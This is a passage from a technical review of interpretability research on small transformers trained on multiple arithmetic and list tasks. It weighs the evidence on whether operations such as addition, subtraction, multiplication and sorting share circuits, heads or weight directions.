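Reuse is unsurprising in a network that starts with a working addition circuit. Training changes weights in small steps, and adapting a circuit that already gathers the right digits may take fewer steps than building another. The researchers also inserted the weights into the early layers and heads because they thought this placement made reuse most likely. So we can't infer from this network's counts what a network does when it learns both operations from the start.

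The table gives some evidence that copying mattered. The inserted nodes serve an average of 2.3 classes each, compared with 1.5 for the other nodes. At least 34 inserted nodes must serve both addition and positive-answer subtraction, while the same reasoning requires at least one of the other 48 nodes to do so. But the nodes' positions could explain the difference, even if the copied weights had no effect. The inserted nodes are in early layers, where any method of adding or subtracting has to bring pairs of digits together, while many of the others are in the extra layer and the extra head.

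Mixed networks that started from random weights are the better comparison. The later version of the paper reports that their nodes also serve both operations, so reuse doesn't require copying. It is harder to tell how much copying increases reuse, because the table of inserted nodes has no equivalent for networks without insertions, and only 4 of the 14 accurate mixed networks started from random weights.

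The total number of used nodes gives a rough check, because networks trained from scratch should need more nodes if they keep the operations apart. Of two six-digit networks with the same shape, seed and number of training steps, the one trained from scratch uses 80 nodes and the one that started from addition weights uses 98. At seven digits the order reverses, with 148 nodes for the network trained from scratch and 142 for the other. These totals don't suggest that copying the addition weights produced a smaller, more thoroughly shared circuit. But they don't show which nodes serve which operation, and a convincing test would need counts for each class from several networks of both kinds.

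The researchers also tried to stop the inserted weights from adapting by copying the original addition weights back in every 100 training steps. This lowered accuracy, especially when they restored the MLP layers as well as the attention heads. A network with only its attention heads restored made 3 errors per million additions and 8 per million subtractions, while another with both restored made 17 and 3,120. Six-digit networks that started from addition weights and then trained freely made at most 5 errors per million on either operation.

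These numbers come from one network per condition, and the networks differ in shape, so they are weak evidence. They are consistent with what heads and MLPs can compute. If a head's attention depends only on position, its output is the sum of a contribution from each digit. No such sum can produce the last digit of $D_n + D'_n$ for every pair of digits, because that digit jumps from 9 back to 0. The jump requires a nonlinear step, which the MLP can supply. A head can bring two digits together in the same way for addition and subtraction, but an MLP has to learn a new computation to turn them into an answer.

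Quirke and colleagues call heads "polysemantic" when they serve all three question classes, and describe those heads as computing the sum and both differences in parallel. But a head that only fetches two digits would also serve all three classes, and researchers can't tell the two cases apart by ablation.

### Choosing among the three answers

Quirke and colleagues propose that in a mixed network, some heads put all three candidate digits into the residual stream at each answer position, while others read the operator and the sign. An MLP layer would then pick the candidate that matches the operator and sign. For a column with 8 and 1, the stream would hold 9, 7 and 3, and the MLP layer would pick 7 if the question has "−" and the answer has "+".

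Ablation supports parts of this account by showing which nodes matter for each question class. Attention patterns show that some heads attend to the operator and the sign from the answer positions, and in one six-digit network the same head does this for nearly every answer digit. But the selection step itself is a hypothesis, as the February 2025 version says, because none of this evidence shows an MLP selecting among three finished digits.

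The later version tests the step by patching. In a six-digit mixed network, the researchers replaced the whole state that feeds the final selection during a subtraction question. In 96% of cases, the answer changed to the correct digit for addition. They also looked for a single direction in that state that would switch between the operations, but moving the state along such a direction never flipped an answer. The task signal seems to be spread over many dimensions, at least in this network, the only one in which they tested this.

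This late switch still changes the answer, which suggests the compute-all design rather than delegation. But if the copied state came from an addition question with the same digits, it may already have contained the sum. This possibility is harder to dismiss because no single direction produced the flip. It required copying the whole state, which may have transferred more than the choice of operation.

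Alternatively, a late MLP that receives both digits, the operator and the sign could compute only the digit needed for the answer, so the three candidate digits would never exist together. The patch would flip the answer in that case too. To distinguish the two possibilities, a researcher would have to find the unused candidates, such as the 3 in the residual stream while the network processes 8+1. Altering only that 3 should then change the answer after a late switch to negative-answer subtraction. If it didn't, the final MLP would be getting its digit from somewhere else.

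The same network represents the settled borrow along nearly the same direction whether a subtraction's answer is positive or negative, with a cosine of about 0.9 between the two directions. The direction for the carry in addition is almost perpendicular to the borrow direction, with a cosine of about 0.21. So the two kinds of subtraction seem to share a representation of the borrow, while addition represents its carry separately, even though the operations share many of their nodes.

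This is evidence against the shortcut of converting the second number and adding. A network that subtracted that way would use the same carry for both operations, so one direction would be enough to represent it. The network could still convert the carry into a different form after computing it, so a difference in direction doesn't rule out the shortcut. But on this evidence, addition and subtraction look like two separate computations that run in many of the same nodes.

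### When heads divide up a single operation

The nodes in the mixed networks serve several operations, but they still specialise. One node handles the digits of a certain column and another handles its carry. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how the steps of one operation are distributed among heads. They trained a one-layer transformer with three heads to multiply a multi-digit number by a single digit, writing the answer from the units upwards. Then they ablated each head and measured the loss (higher for worse predictions) on questions that require particular steps.

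| Head ablated | Digit products | Carries | Carries that cause further carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Head 0 | 0.315 | 7.846 | 0.784 |
| Head 1 | 0.632 | 0.979 | 6.161 |
| Head 2 | 5.552 | 1.258 | 1.116 |

Each step depends mainly on one head, but ablating that head also impairs other steps. Some of these effects are too large to call minor, as Qiu and colleagues do. Without head 2, the loss on carries is 1.258, more than half the loss of about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) for a network that gives all ten digits equal probability. Some spillover is to be expected, because handling the carry correctly can't produce the right answer if the network gets the product of two digits wrong.

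The number of heads also affects how neatly the steps appear to be divided among them. The researchers chose three because it gave the clearest separation in the attention patterns. With fewer heads, a single head performed several steps, and accuracy fell from 99.8% with three heads to 83.6% with one. With more than three, several heads performed the same step. A study of only a six-head version would have found more duplication and less specialisation, even though that network learned the task equally well.

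A head that specialises in one step can still serve more than one operation. In Quirke and colleagues' mixed networks, nodes that computed digit sums for addition also computed digit differences for subtraction, and nodes that computed carries also computed borrows. Multiplication has carries too, so a network trained on both addition and multiplication might use the same head for both. Qiu and colleagues' ablations cover only multiplication, so they don't show whether this happens.

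## Several algorithms in the same weights: networks trained on several modular operations

The networks of Quirke and colleagues work digit by digit, so much of what their operations share involves columns and carries. Modular arithmetic on single tokens has no columns or carries. A network that must compute 50 + 60 modulo 97 receives two symbols and has to learn from examples how the 97 symbols are ordered. Nanda proposed using this kind of arithmetic to study shared circuits as an open problem, and researchers understand modular addition well enough to predict which of its steps another operation could reuse.

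### Grokking

Addition modulo 97 has only 97² = 9,409 possible questions. Researchers train a network on some of them, often 30% or 50%, and test it on the rest. Such networks typically grok, meaning that their accuracy on the unseen questions reaches nearly 100% only long after they have memorised the training questions. In one informal replication, a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113 memorised its training questions in about 200 epochs (passes through the training data) but needed about 12,000 to do as well on unseen ones.

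The network changes more gradually than its accuracy does. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, divide training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. A general algorithm forms while the memorised answers are still in place, and cleanup then removes those answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), accuracy jumps only during cleanup because the memorised answers had been interfering with the general algorithm.

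In most of these experiments, weight decay pushes the network to generalise by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes how weight decay favours generalising circuits over memorising ones, because they reach the same confidence with smaller weights. Weight decay isn't always necessary, since Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, observed grokking without it in a two-layer network that had no attention and was trained by plain gradient descent.

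### How a network adds with waves

Nanda and colleagues recovered the algorithm for modular addition from the trained weights and confirmed it with ablations. For a modulus $p$, the network uses a few whole numbers $k$, the key frequencies, and the corresponding angles $\omega_k = 2\pi k/p$. The embedding turns the number $a$ into the cosine and sine of the angle $\alpha = \omega_k a$, which give a point on a circle, and does the same for $b$ with the angle $\beta = \omega_k b$. Attention and the MLP then combine the two points:

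$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The result is a point at the sum of the two angles. For every possible answer $c$, the output matrix computes a weighted sum of

$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$$

over the key frequencies. Each of these cosines equals 1 when $c$ is the correct answer and is smaller otherwise.

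With $k = 1$, adding 3 + 5 modulo 7 means turning three sevenths of a circle and then five sevenths. The total, eight sevenths, ends at the same place as one seventh, so the answer is 1. With only this frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours 0 and 2 each score 0.62. If the network adds up the frequencies 1, 2 and 3 with equal weight, the correct answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5. Extra frequencies matter more for larger moduli. Modulo 113, a single frequency would separate the best answer from the next by less than 0.002.

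*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that trained networks use three to eight frequencies. The choice of frequencies is largely accidental, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces it to the random initial weights.

### What the operations could share

Subtraction needs the same four products of sines and cosines:

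$$\cos(\alpha-\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta + \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha-\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta - \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Only two signs differ, so a network could compute the products once and use the operator to set the signs. It could also reverse the sign of $\sin\beta$ before multiplying, which is equivalent to replacing $b$ with $-b$ and then adding.

Gromov's network shows how close the two operations can be. Each hidden unit adds one wave in $a$ to one wave in $b$ and squares the result. With phases $\varphi$ and $\psi$, the square contains both

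$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b) + \varphi + \psi) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(\omega_k(a-b) + \varphi - \psi).$$

For addition, Gromov gives the output weights the phase $\varphi + \psi$. The waves for the sum then reinforce one another across units, while the other waves have random phases and roughly cancel. By the same reasoning, a second set of output weights with the phase $\varphi - \psi$ would read off the difference from the same units. Such a network would compute both answers every time, using every unit for both operations.

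Relabelling the numbers shows how multiplication is related to addition. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and the exponent is called the number's discrete logarithm.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying numbers modulo 7 adds their logarithms modulo 6. For example, the logarithms of 2 and 4 happen to be 2 and 4, which add to 6, or 0 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 0 is 1, and 2 × 4 = 8 is 1 modulo 7. The same method works for any prime $p$, with logarithms added modulo $p-1$. Zero has no logarithm, so a network must handle it separately, but modulo 97 it appears in only 193 of the 9,409 questions.

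A network that multiplies this way places each number on the circle according to its logarithm, so it needs a different embedding from the one used for addition. After that, it only has to add angles. Addition and multiplication could therefore share the middle of the network, while addition and subtraction could share the embedding as well. Gromov shows that the addition solution also works for $x^2+y^2$ if the first layer represents $x^2$ and $y^2$ instead of $x$ and $y$.

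Gromov found no formula for multiplication, and early measurements suggested that networks multiply in a much messier way than they add. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, found that a multiplication network uses all frequencies about equally. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the method of analysis rather than the networks. The usual Fourier transform breaks the embedding into waves in the numbers themselves, which suits addition but not multiplication. When the numbers are sorted by discrete logarithm, the embedding contains only a few waves. The mathematics supports this explanation, because a pair of sine and cosine waves in the logarithms contains every nonzero frequency at equal strength when rewritten as waves in the numbers themselves.

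Training dynamics also support this. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, shifted trained networks slightly along the main directions of their recent weight updates and measured how much their response to each input changed. For multiplication, the strongest frequency accounted for 5% of the leading direction's pattern when the inputs were sorted by product and 32% when they were sorted by logarithm. Sorting by logarithm lowered this share for addition, so the method doesn't raise the share for every pattern. These spectra come from a single random seed.

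### Addition and subtraction in one network

The informal replication then trained its transformer on addition and subtraction together, modulo 79, with inputs of the form "a + b =" and "a - b =". All three runs grokked, after about 18,000 epochs compared with 12,000 for addition alone with the larger modulus. Having fewer examples of each operation could have caused the delay, since the smaller modulus cut the number of questions per operation from 12,769 to 6,241. Without an addition-only network modulo 79 for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the operations also hindered each other.

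The experimenter then measured how strongly each wave appeared in the output scores. For addition, frequency 28 stood out. For subtraction, frequency 8 was strongest, but all the values were low. The experimenter suggests that the operations may rely on different pathways through the network.

Addition and subtraction may use separate circuits, but different key frequencies are weak evidence for this. A network trained on addition alone already uses several frequencies at different strengths, and these depend on its random initial weights. One embedding could hold frequencies 28 and 8 for both operations, and the output could weight them differently for each. The low values for subtraction may also mean that the measurement missed part of what the network does. A more direct test would remove frequency 28 from the network's activations and check whether subtraction still works.

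In a control experiment without the operator token, training accuracy stopped near 86% and the network never grokked. The experimenter takes this as a failure even to memorise the training questions. In fact the labels impose a ceiling of about that height. Without the operator, $a+b$ and $a-b$ are the same input, and modulo 79 their answers agree only if $b$ is 0. If both versions of a question are in the training set, the network can get only one of them right. With a share $r$ of all questions used for training, the highest possible training accuracy is on average

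$$1 - \frac{r}{2}\cdot\frac{78}{79}.$$

For $r = 0.3$ this gives 85%, and chance variation in which questions are drawn can account for the remaining point. The write-up doesn't state $r$, but 0.3 is common in this research, including in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026). Grokking was also impossible, because a network without the operator can answer at most about half of all questions correctly. If it reaches 85% on the training set, it can reach no more than about 36% on the rest. The control confirms that the network needs to know the task, but provides no information about its circuits.

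### Moving trained parts between operations

Furuta and colleagues had already tested what operations share by moving parts of one trained network into another. They trained one-layer transformers on single operations modulo 97 until they grokked. Then they put either the embedding or the body (the attention and MLP weights) into a new network, froze that part, and trained the remaining weights on another operation. If the new network groks sooner, the frozen part is useful for both operations.

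A frozen addition embedding speeds up learning subtraction, and vice versa. Neither helps with multiplication, and a frozen multiplication embedding hinders both. However, a frozen body from either addition or multiplication speeds up learning the other. This pattern is expected from discrete logarithms, because the two operations need different arrangements of the numbers but the same way of combining them.

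Results for more complicated expressions partly agree. The table gives the smallest share of questions a network had to train on to grok. "None" means the network did not grok with any share tried.

| Expression | No frozen part | Addition embedding | Addition body | Multiplication embedding | Multiplication body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2a+b$ | 50% | 30% | 30% | None | 30% |
| $ab+b$ | 50% | None | 30% | 40% | 30% |
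| $(a+b)^3$ | 30% | 30% | None | None | None |

The expression $ab+b$ equals $(a+1)b$, so it is multiplication with one input shifted. Either body helps with it, while the addition embedding makes it impossible to learn. The last row, $(a+b)^3$, is harder to reconcile with a general-purpose body. A network could compute it by adding as usual and relabelling the output, yet a frozen addition body prevents it from learning the task at all, possibly because the body carries only a few waves, too few to distinguish the cubes.

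Subtraction didn't fit the pattern, because its frozen body didn't help a new network learn addition or multiplication. Furuta and colleagues infer that addition and subtraction use quite different algorithms despite their similar embeddings. But the frozen body didn't help a new network learn subtraction either. That body certainly contains a way to subtract, so the failure must come from the difficulty of training a new embedding and output to fit it. The failed transfer to addition therefore can't show that the algorithms differ. Successful transfer is better evidence, although a frozen body with random weights would still be a useful comparison.

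Other networks were trained on several operations at once, with an operator token indicating which one to compute. Networks trained on addition, subtraction or multiplication alone grokked with 30% of the questions, but the mixture needed a larger share, and multiplication improved most slowly. The mixed network's embedding combined the few strong frequencies typical of addition with the even spread typical of multiplication. Its output scores had the same frequency pattern for addition and subtraction. These patterns differed much more between networks trained on each operation alone, so joint training may have made them more similar. This fits poorly with the suggestion of separate pathways in the network modulo 79, though similar frequency patterns don't prove that the same neurons produced them.

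Training on several operations together can help a network learn a harder one. With 30% of the questions, a network trained on $a^2+ab+b^2$ alone didn't grok it, but a network trained on it together with $a^2+b^2$ and $(a+b)^2$ did. Furuta and colleagues conclude that the three need the same representations. This is plausible because $a^2+ab+b^2$ is half the sum of the other two. Training on $(a+b)^3$ and $a^3+ab$ together improved accuracy on the harder expression, but the network still didn't fully generalise on it.

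### Three operations with separate outputs

Joint training also slowed grokking in Xu's networks, which have no operator token and compute every answer on every input. Xu trained some networks with two output heads, one for sums and one for products, and others with a third head for $x^2+y^2$. All of them worked modulo 97 and trained on half of the questions. At the strongest weight decay, 1.0, networks took 2,000 to 3,100 steps to grok any one of the three tasks alone, 9,700 to 16,100 to grok addition and multiplication together, and up to 30,500 to grok all three.

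Xu reports that the three-task networks consistently grok multiplication first, then $x^2+y^2$, then addition. All three random starts at weight decay 1.0 follow this order, but only 3 of the 12 runs at the four weaker settings do. In some of the other runs, two or three tasks grok at the same recorded step, and in one, multiplication comes last. Multiplication is first or tied for first in 14 of the 15 runs, so that part of the claim is better supported than the full order.

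With two tasks, multiplication's average lead is at most 200 steps, while the times vary by hundreds or thousands of steps across random starts. At the weakest setting, 0.1, addition leads by 866 steps on average. The paper's text mentions only one exception at that setting, by 100 steps, which can't be right if the averages are.

To explain the order, Xu argues that $x^2+y^2$ shares multiplicative structure with $xy$ and that addition is algebraically distinct from both. But Gromov's solution treats $x^2+y^2$ as an addition of relabelled inputs, which suggests that it is closer to addition. The order also doesn't match how long each task takes to learn alone, since $x^2+y^2$ is the fastest of the three in Xu's single-task runs. Multiplication was the slowest task in the mixture used by Furuta and colleagues. Their setup had an operator token, a one-layer network and subtraction in place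 of $x^2+y^2$, and any of these differences may affect which task is learned first.

### Few training directions and failed compression

Xu saved the weights at regular intervals during training and computed the directions in which they had moved most. Moving the initial weights along only the top few of these directions was enough to recover over 90% accuracy on every task. Two-task networks needed 5 to 10 directions and three-task networks 3 to 8, in a weight space of more than 300,000 dimensions. Xu concludes that several algorithms overlap in one small subspace.

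The number of directions can't show whether addition and multiplication use the same weights. A trained network is a single point in the space of weights, and a straight line from the initial weights leads to it exactly, so one well-chosen direction would always be enough, however many tasks the network performs. The number of directions reflects how closely the main movements during training line up with that line. The transition is also less sharp than Xu describes. Xu writes that the first direction carries no ability to generalise, but in one three-task run it alone gives 20% accuracy on addition, 37% on multiplication and 48% on $x^2+y^2$, where chance is about 1%.

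Xu contrasts these few directions with ordinary compression, which failed. Pruning all but the largest half of the weight changes reduced accuracy to chance, as did replacing the change in each matrix with a low-rank approximation built from 64 independent patterns instead of the full 128. Even multiplying all the changes by 0.95 destroyed performance. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2025) is a companion paper that cites the 2026 results despite its date. It describes the solutions as "holographic", meaning that the algorithms are spread over all the weight matrices and can't be found in any one of them.

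At least part of this failure has a simpler explanation. Xu compresses the difference between the final weights and the random initial weights. With weight decay 1.0 and Xu's learning rate of 0.001, each step shrinks every weight by 0.1%, so after 13,000 steps only about two millionths of an initial weight remains. The difference therefore has to cancel the initial weights almost exactly. Compressing it disrupts this cancellation and leaves random values in the network. Pruning has the same effect, because a weight whose change is dropped returns to its random initial value rather than to zero.

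The measured differences look much like noise. About half of a typical matrix's patterns capture 90% of its squared size, and about four fifths capture 99%. For a square matrix of independent random numbers, standard theory gives 51% and 77%. Some of the network's matrices aren't square, and random matrices of those shapes would need a larger share of their patterns, so the match is only approximate. Compressing the final weights themselves would be a fairer test.

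The companion paper's own figures also show that compression doesn't always fail. The paper compressed the shared layers of networks of three sizes in the same way, leaving the embedding and output heads intact. This table gives the average accuracy with 64 patterns per matrix.

| Network | Weight decay 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315,000 parameters | 67% | 61% | 22% | 21% | 4% |
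| 580,000 parameters | 87% | 66% | 38% | 29% | 3% |
| 2.2 million parameters | 74% | 75% | 70% | 19% | 8% |

Xu interprets the decline from left to right as evidence that stronger weight decay spreads the algorithm more widely. Leftover initial weights could produce the same decline, since stronger decay tends to shrink the trained weights and so make the leftovers relatively larger. The paper reports one network for each combination of size and weight decay, so it is also unclear how much the figures would vary between random starts.

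### Superposition or separation

Xu describes the overlap of algorithms within the few training directions as "superposition in parameter space". Elhage and colleagues studied a different kind of superposition, in which features share too few dimensions. Xu's smaller networks may not need that kind to represent their inputs, because even with eight frequencies for each of three tasks, the sines and cosines would fill only 48 of the residual stream's 128 dimensions. In the main preprint, Xu argues that the algorithms overlap but later contradicts this, writing that the network accommodates them "via geometric separation rather than superposition".

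The output heads have almost perpendicular weights, but this is weak evidence for separation. In the three-task networks, the cosine between any two heads stays within 0.01 of zero. Each head is a matrix of 97 by 128 numbers, and two random matrices of that size typically have a cosine about 0.009 above or below zero, so we would expect near-zero cosines even without any pressure to keep the tasks apart. The comparison could also miss sharing, because it matches the weights for each answer in one head with those for the same answer in the other. If two heads used the same waves but assigned them to answers in a different order, the cosine would still be near zero.

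Xu also cites the gradients, the directions in which training on each task pushes the shared weights. At weight decay 1.0, the cosine between the gradients for different tasks is 0.24 to 0.38. Random directions among hundreds of thousands of weights would have a cosine of about 0.002, so the tasks push the shared weights in noticeably similar directions, although Xu treats these values as low. At weight decay 0.5, the similarity mostly disappears, and the cosine is sometimes negative.

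The companion paper's removal test is more informative. For each task, Xu removed the ten weight directions to which that task's loss was most sensitive. Removing addition's directions lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and left the other tasks within about one point. Some of this selectivity is automatic, because some of the directions can lie in addition's output head, which the other tasks don't use. But within the shared layers, a task's directions still mattered about 5 to 16 times as much to that task as to the others. This is evidence that the tasks depend on partly different directions in the same weight matrices, even if they share every attention head and neuron.

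Xu also found a sign of circuit reuse between tasks. In a network trained on $x^2+y^2$ alone, frequency 26 made up 9% of the pattern that Xu measured by shifting the weights. After joint training with addition and multiplication, it made up 20%. Frequency 26 is also the main one in a network trained only on addition, so Xu suggests that the joint network reuses part of its addition circuit for $x^2+y^2$. Most of the pattern remains unexplained, though, and the joint network may not add with the same frequency as the separate addition network. Removing frequency 26 from the joint network's shared layers and testing all three tasks would show whether addition and $x^2+y^2$ both depend on it.

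## Switching by instruction: networks that copy, sort and group lists

A network that adds modulo 97 gives its answer in one token, but one that sorts or copies a list has to write many tokens and find the next item at each step. In a transformer, finding that item depends on attention heads, because only they move information between positions. If the input also contains an instruction such as "sort" or "reverse", researchers can test whether the network uses different heads when the instruction changes or whether the same heads attend to different items.

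### Sorting with a single head

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained one-layer transformers without MLPs to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. The input is the list, then a separator token, then the part of the sorted list the network has written so far. One attention head is enough to sort the list. At each step it attends most strongly to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one, and copies that number to the output.

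Take the list 7, 2, 9, 4. Suppose that a number's attention score drops by 2 for every unit by which it exceeds the current number, and that numbers which aren't larger score too low to matter. Attention weights are exponentials of the scores, so a score lower by 2 means about 7 times less attention. If the separator counts as 0, the head works through the list like this:

| Current token | Larger numbers in the list | Attention | Output |
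|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 2, 4, 7, 9 | 98% on 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4, 7, 9 | 99.7% on 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7, 9 | 98% on 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 9 | 100% on 9 | 9 |

The head doesn't need to track the numbers it has already written, because they are never larger than the current one. Numbers that are close together are harder to tell apart. If the list had an 8 instead of the 7, the head would put only 88% of its attention on the 8 when 8 should come next, and 12% on the 9.

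An attention head uses one set of weights to choose a number and another to copy it. A network that copied the list unsorted could use the same copying weights but attend to the next item in input order rather than sorted order. Sorting and copying could therefore share a head if the instruction changes where the head attends.

Heads can also specialise when a network is trained on only one task. In networks with two heads, Urdshals and Urdshals found that each head usually learned to copy its own ranges of numbers. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted training lists were 2.2 apart on average instead of 4.7, one head copied every number and the other lowered the scores of the numbers it attended to. Ablating the second head made the network slightly less confident but did not change its accuracy. So when two heads specialise in a network trained on several tasks, the difference between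 the tasks may not be the cause.

### Six tasks on the same list

Each item that Li and McClelland's network receives has one of five shapes, one of five colours and one of five textures. This table leaves out texture and shows the six correct outputs for the list "red circle, blue square, red square, blue circle" if circles come before squares and red comes before blue.

| Task | Correct output |
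|---|---|
| Copy | red circle, blue square, red square, blue circle |
| Reverse | blue circle, red square, blue square, red circle |
| Group by shape | red circle, blue circle, blue square, red square |
| Group by colour | red circle, red square, blue square, blue circle |
| Sort by shape, then colour | red circle, blue circle, red square, blue square |
| Sort by colour, then shape | red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square |

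Grouping keeps the input order within each group, so the network needs information about that order. Li and McClelland labelled the items in each list with random whole numbers in increasing order, and the network had to output each item with its label. They trained on lists of 5 to 25 items and tested on lists of up to 50. The labels make it possible to handle the longer lists because the training lists already use numbers from the whole range, whereas ordinary position codes beyond 25 would not have appeared in training.

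In a sense, all six tasks are sorts. Copying sorts by label, reversing sorts by label in descending order, and grouping by colour sorts by colour and then by label. A network could therefore use the task token to give each item a rank, then attend to the item with the next rank, much as the single head does with numbers.

Before combining the tasks, the researchers trained a separate network on each one. Networks with one layer and one attention head learned to copy and to reverse, with at least 99% accuracy on the long lists. A network with this design didn't learn to sort by shape, colour and texture. It got 76% of item features right and placed the first and last items correctly, but not those in the middle. A network with two layers of one head each reached 99.6% on sorting.

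Li and McClelland suggest that one layer is overburdened when it must both relate the items to one another and read out the next one. The way attention scores are computed suggests a more specific obstacle. In this network an item's vector is the sum of a vector for its shape, one for its colour and so on, so its attention score in the first layer is also a sum, with one term for each feature. Suppose the colour order is red, purple, blue, and the current item is a purple circle. If the list contains a red circle and a blue circle, the next item is the blue one, so blue must score higher than red. If the only items left are a red square and a blue square, the next item is the red one, so red must score higher than blue, and the head can't satisfy both requirements. Plain numbers don't cause this problem, because each number has its own vector.

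A second layer lets the network handle the two levels separately. In the two-layer sorters, the first head spread its attention over items of the same shape as the current one, and the second head attended almost exclusively to the item that came next.

### Where extra heads help

Two layers with one head each were not enough for all six tasks together. On long lists, the network still averaged 83% accuracy on item features, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 64% for reversing to 89% for copying, and results varied widely among the four random starts. The researchers didn't test why this network fell short. If all six tasks can be rewritten as sorts, one head per layer might be enough in principle, and the difficulty may lie in training such a network or in its small MLPs, which had only 64 neurons each.

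Adding heads to the second layer helped much more than adding them to the first. The next table gives average accuracy on item features in long lists. The networks all have the same number of parameters, so the higher accuracies don't come from larger networks.

| Where the extra heads are | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads | 6 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer only | 96% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
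| First layer only | 69% | 68% | 78% | 98% |
| Both layers | 97% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Most networks with extra heads only in the first layer did worse on average than the network with no extra heads. Their results varied widely between random starts, with standard deviations of about 20 points, so these networks may be unreliable to train rather than incapable of the tasks.

Li and McClelland think a narrow first layer suits these tasks because several of them start by grouping items on the same feature. The second layer's role also matters. It selects the next item, so a network with only one head in that layer must use that head to follow six different orders.

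### What the task token changes

The network learned a vector for each task token. The vectors for the two sorting tasks were very similar, and the vector for copying was similar to those for reversing and for the two grouping tasks. This makes sense because copying, reversing and grouping all depend on the labels, while sorting depends mainly on the features. The network may still use different components for tasks with similar vectors.

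The head ablations are more direct evidence. The researchers removed one head at a time from their most accurate network, which had one head in the first layer and four in the second. Most heads contributed to several tasks, and none was strongly selective for a single task. Some sharing was unavoidable because the second layer had only four heads for six tasks. The best candidate for a shared component with a single function is a second-layer head that attended to the first item of the next group in all the grouping and sorting tasks. Removing it lowered accuracy on those tasks.

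Another head considerably improved accuracy when the network had to continue from its own outputs, but removing it did little harm to any task when the researchers supplied the correct previous items at every step. An ablation matrix can therefore make a useful component look redundant if the test is too easy.

Joint training also changed what the first layer did. In a network trained only to sort, the first head attended to other items of the same shape. The six-task network could group and sort with its first layer attending only to the task token. After that layer, the items' vectors clustered by shape when the task was to group by shape, and by colour when the task was to group by colour. This fits the idea that the first layer re-encodes the items for the current task so that the second layer can find the next item.

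In the test that restricted attention, Li and McClelland kept only the second layer's attention to the correct next item and set the rest to zero. This would have removed any attention a head also gave to a wrong item, so the test is weaker than it looks. It shows that the network can read out the right item, but not that it can find that item with so little information.

On this evidence, the network contains a task signal that changes how heads process the items more than which heads the network uses. But a head that serves six tasks could use different directions in its output for each. The researchers didn't ablate anything smaller than a head, and they didn't patch the task signal from one run into another. This early work, from 2022, used four random starts per design. Later researchers have used finer methods, such as the learned masks that Mondorf and colleagues applied to string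 editing.

### The same task with different circuits

Later work on sorting gives another reason for caution. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, to sort plain numbers, although one layer would have been enough. Every network they compared perfectly sorted lists of the length it was trained on. When they removed the second attention layer, some networks stayed at 100% accuracy and others fell to about 0%.

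The kind of network that emerged depended on the random initial weights. When both layers were initialised at the same scale, 26 of 100 networks came to need the second attention layer. Making the second layer's initial weights 30% larger raised the number to 100, and making the first layer's 20% larger lowered it to zero. The outcome also depended on capacity. In one set of experiments, every network with 32-dimensional vectors used the second layer, and none with 80-dimensional vectors did.

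In the networks that need both layers, the first head seems to provide an upper limit for the search. Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first head to attend to a number of their choice while the current number was 250. The second head then usually attended to a number between 250 and the chosen one. When the chosen number was far away, the effect levelled off, and the second head attended to numbers around 300 at most.

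These networks also sorted much longer lists than they had trained on, while the others failed. Longer lists drawn from the same range have smaller gaps between their numbers, and the networks that used only one attention layer couldn't sort consecutive numbers even in short lists. But when the task was to find the minimum of a list, the networks that relied on one attention layer did better on longer lists.

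A difference between two networks' circuits may come from their initial weights rather than the tasks they learned. Li and McClelland ran their ablations on their best-performing networks, so we don't know how much the heads' roles would vary across many random initialisations.

### When one head cannot serve two tasks

Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, prove that finding both the smallest and the largest number in a list can require separate heads. A single small head can provide either answer, but to provide both at once it needs many more dimensions, much higher precision or enormously long vectors.

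The theorem concerns a head with a fixed query, so each number $i$ has a fixed positive attention weight $\alpha_i$ before normalisation, and a value vector $v_i$. For the list $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the head outputs the weighted average

$$\frac{\sum_j \alpha_{x_j} v_{x_j}}{\sum_j \alpha_{x_j}} .$$

Two linear read-outs then turn this vector into scores for every possible minimum and every possible maximum. If the numbers run from 1 to $M$, both read-outs can be right on every list only if

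$$d\,(1+p+\log_2 \ell) \;\ge\; \min\left\{\left\lfloor 1+\sqrt{M-1}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \tfrac{n-1}{2}\right\rfloor\right\}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of the value vectors, $p$ is the number of binary digits after the point in each entry, and $\ell$ is the maximum length of a value vector.

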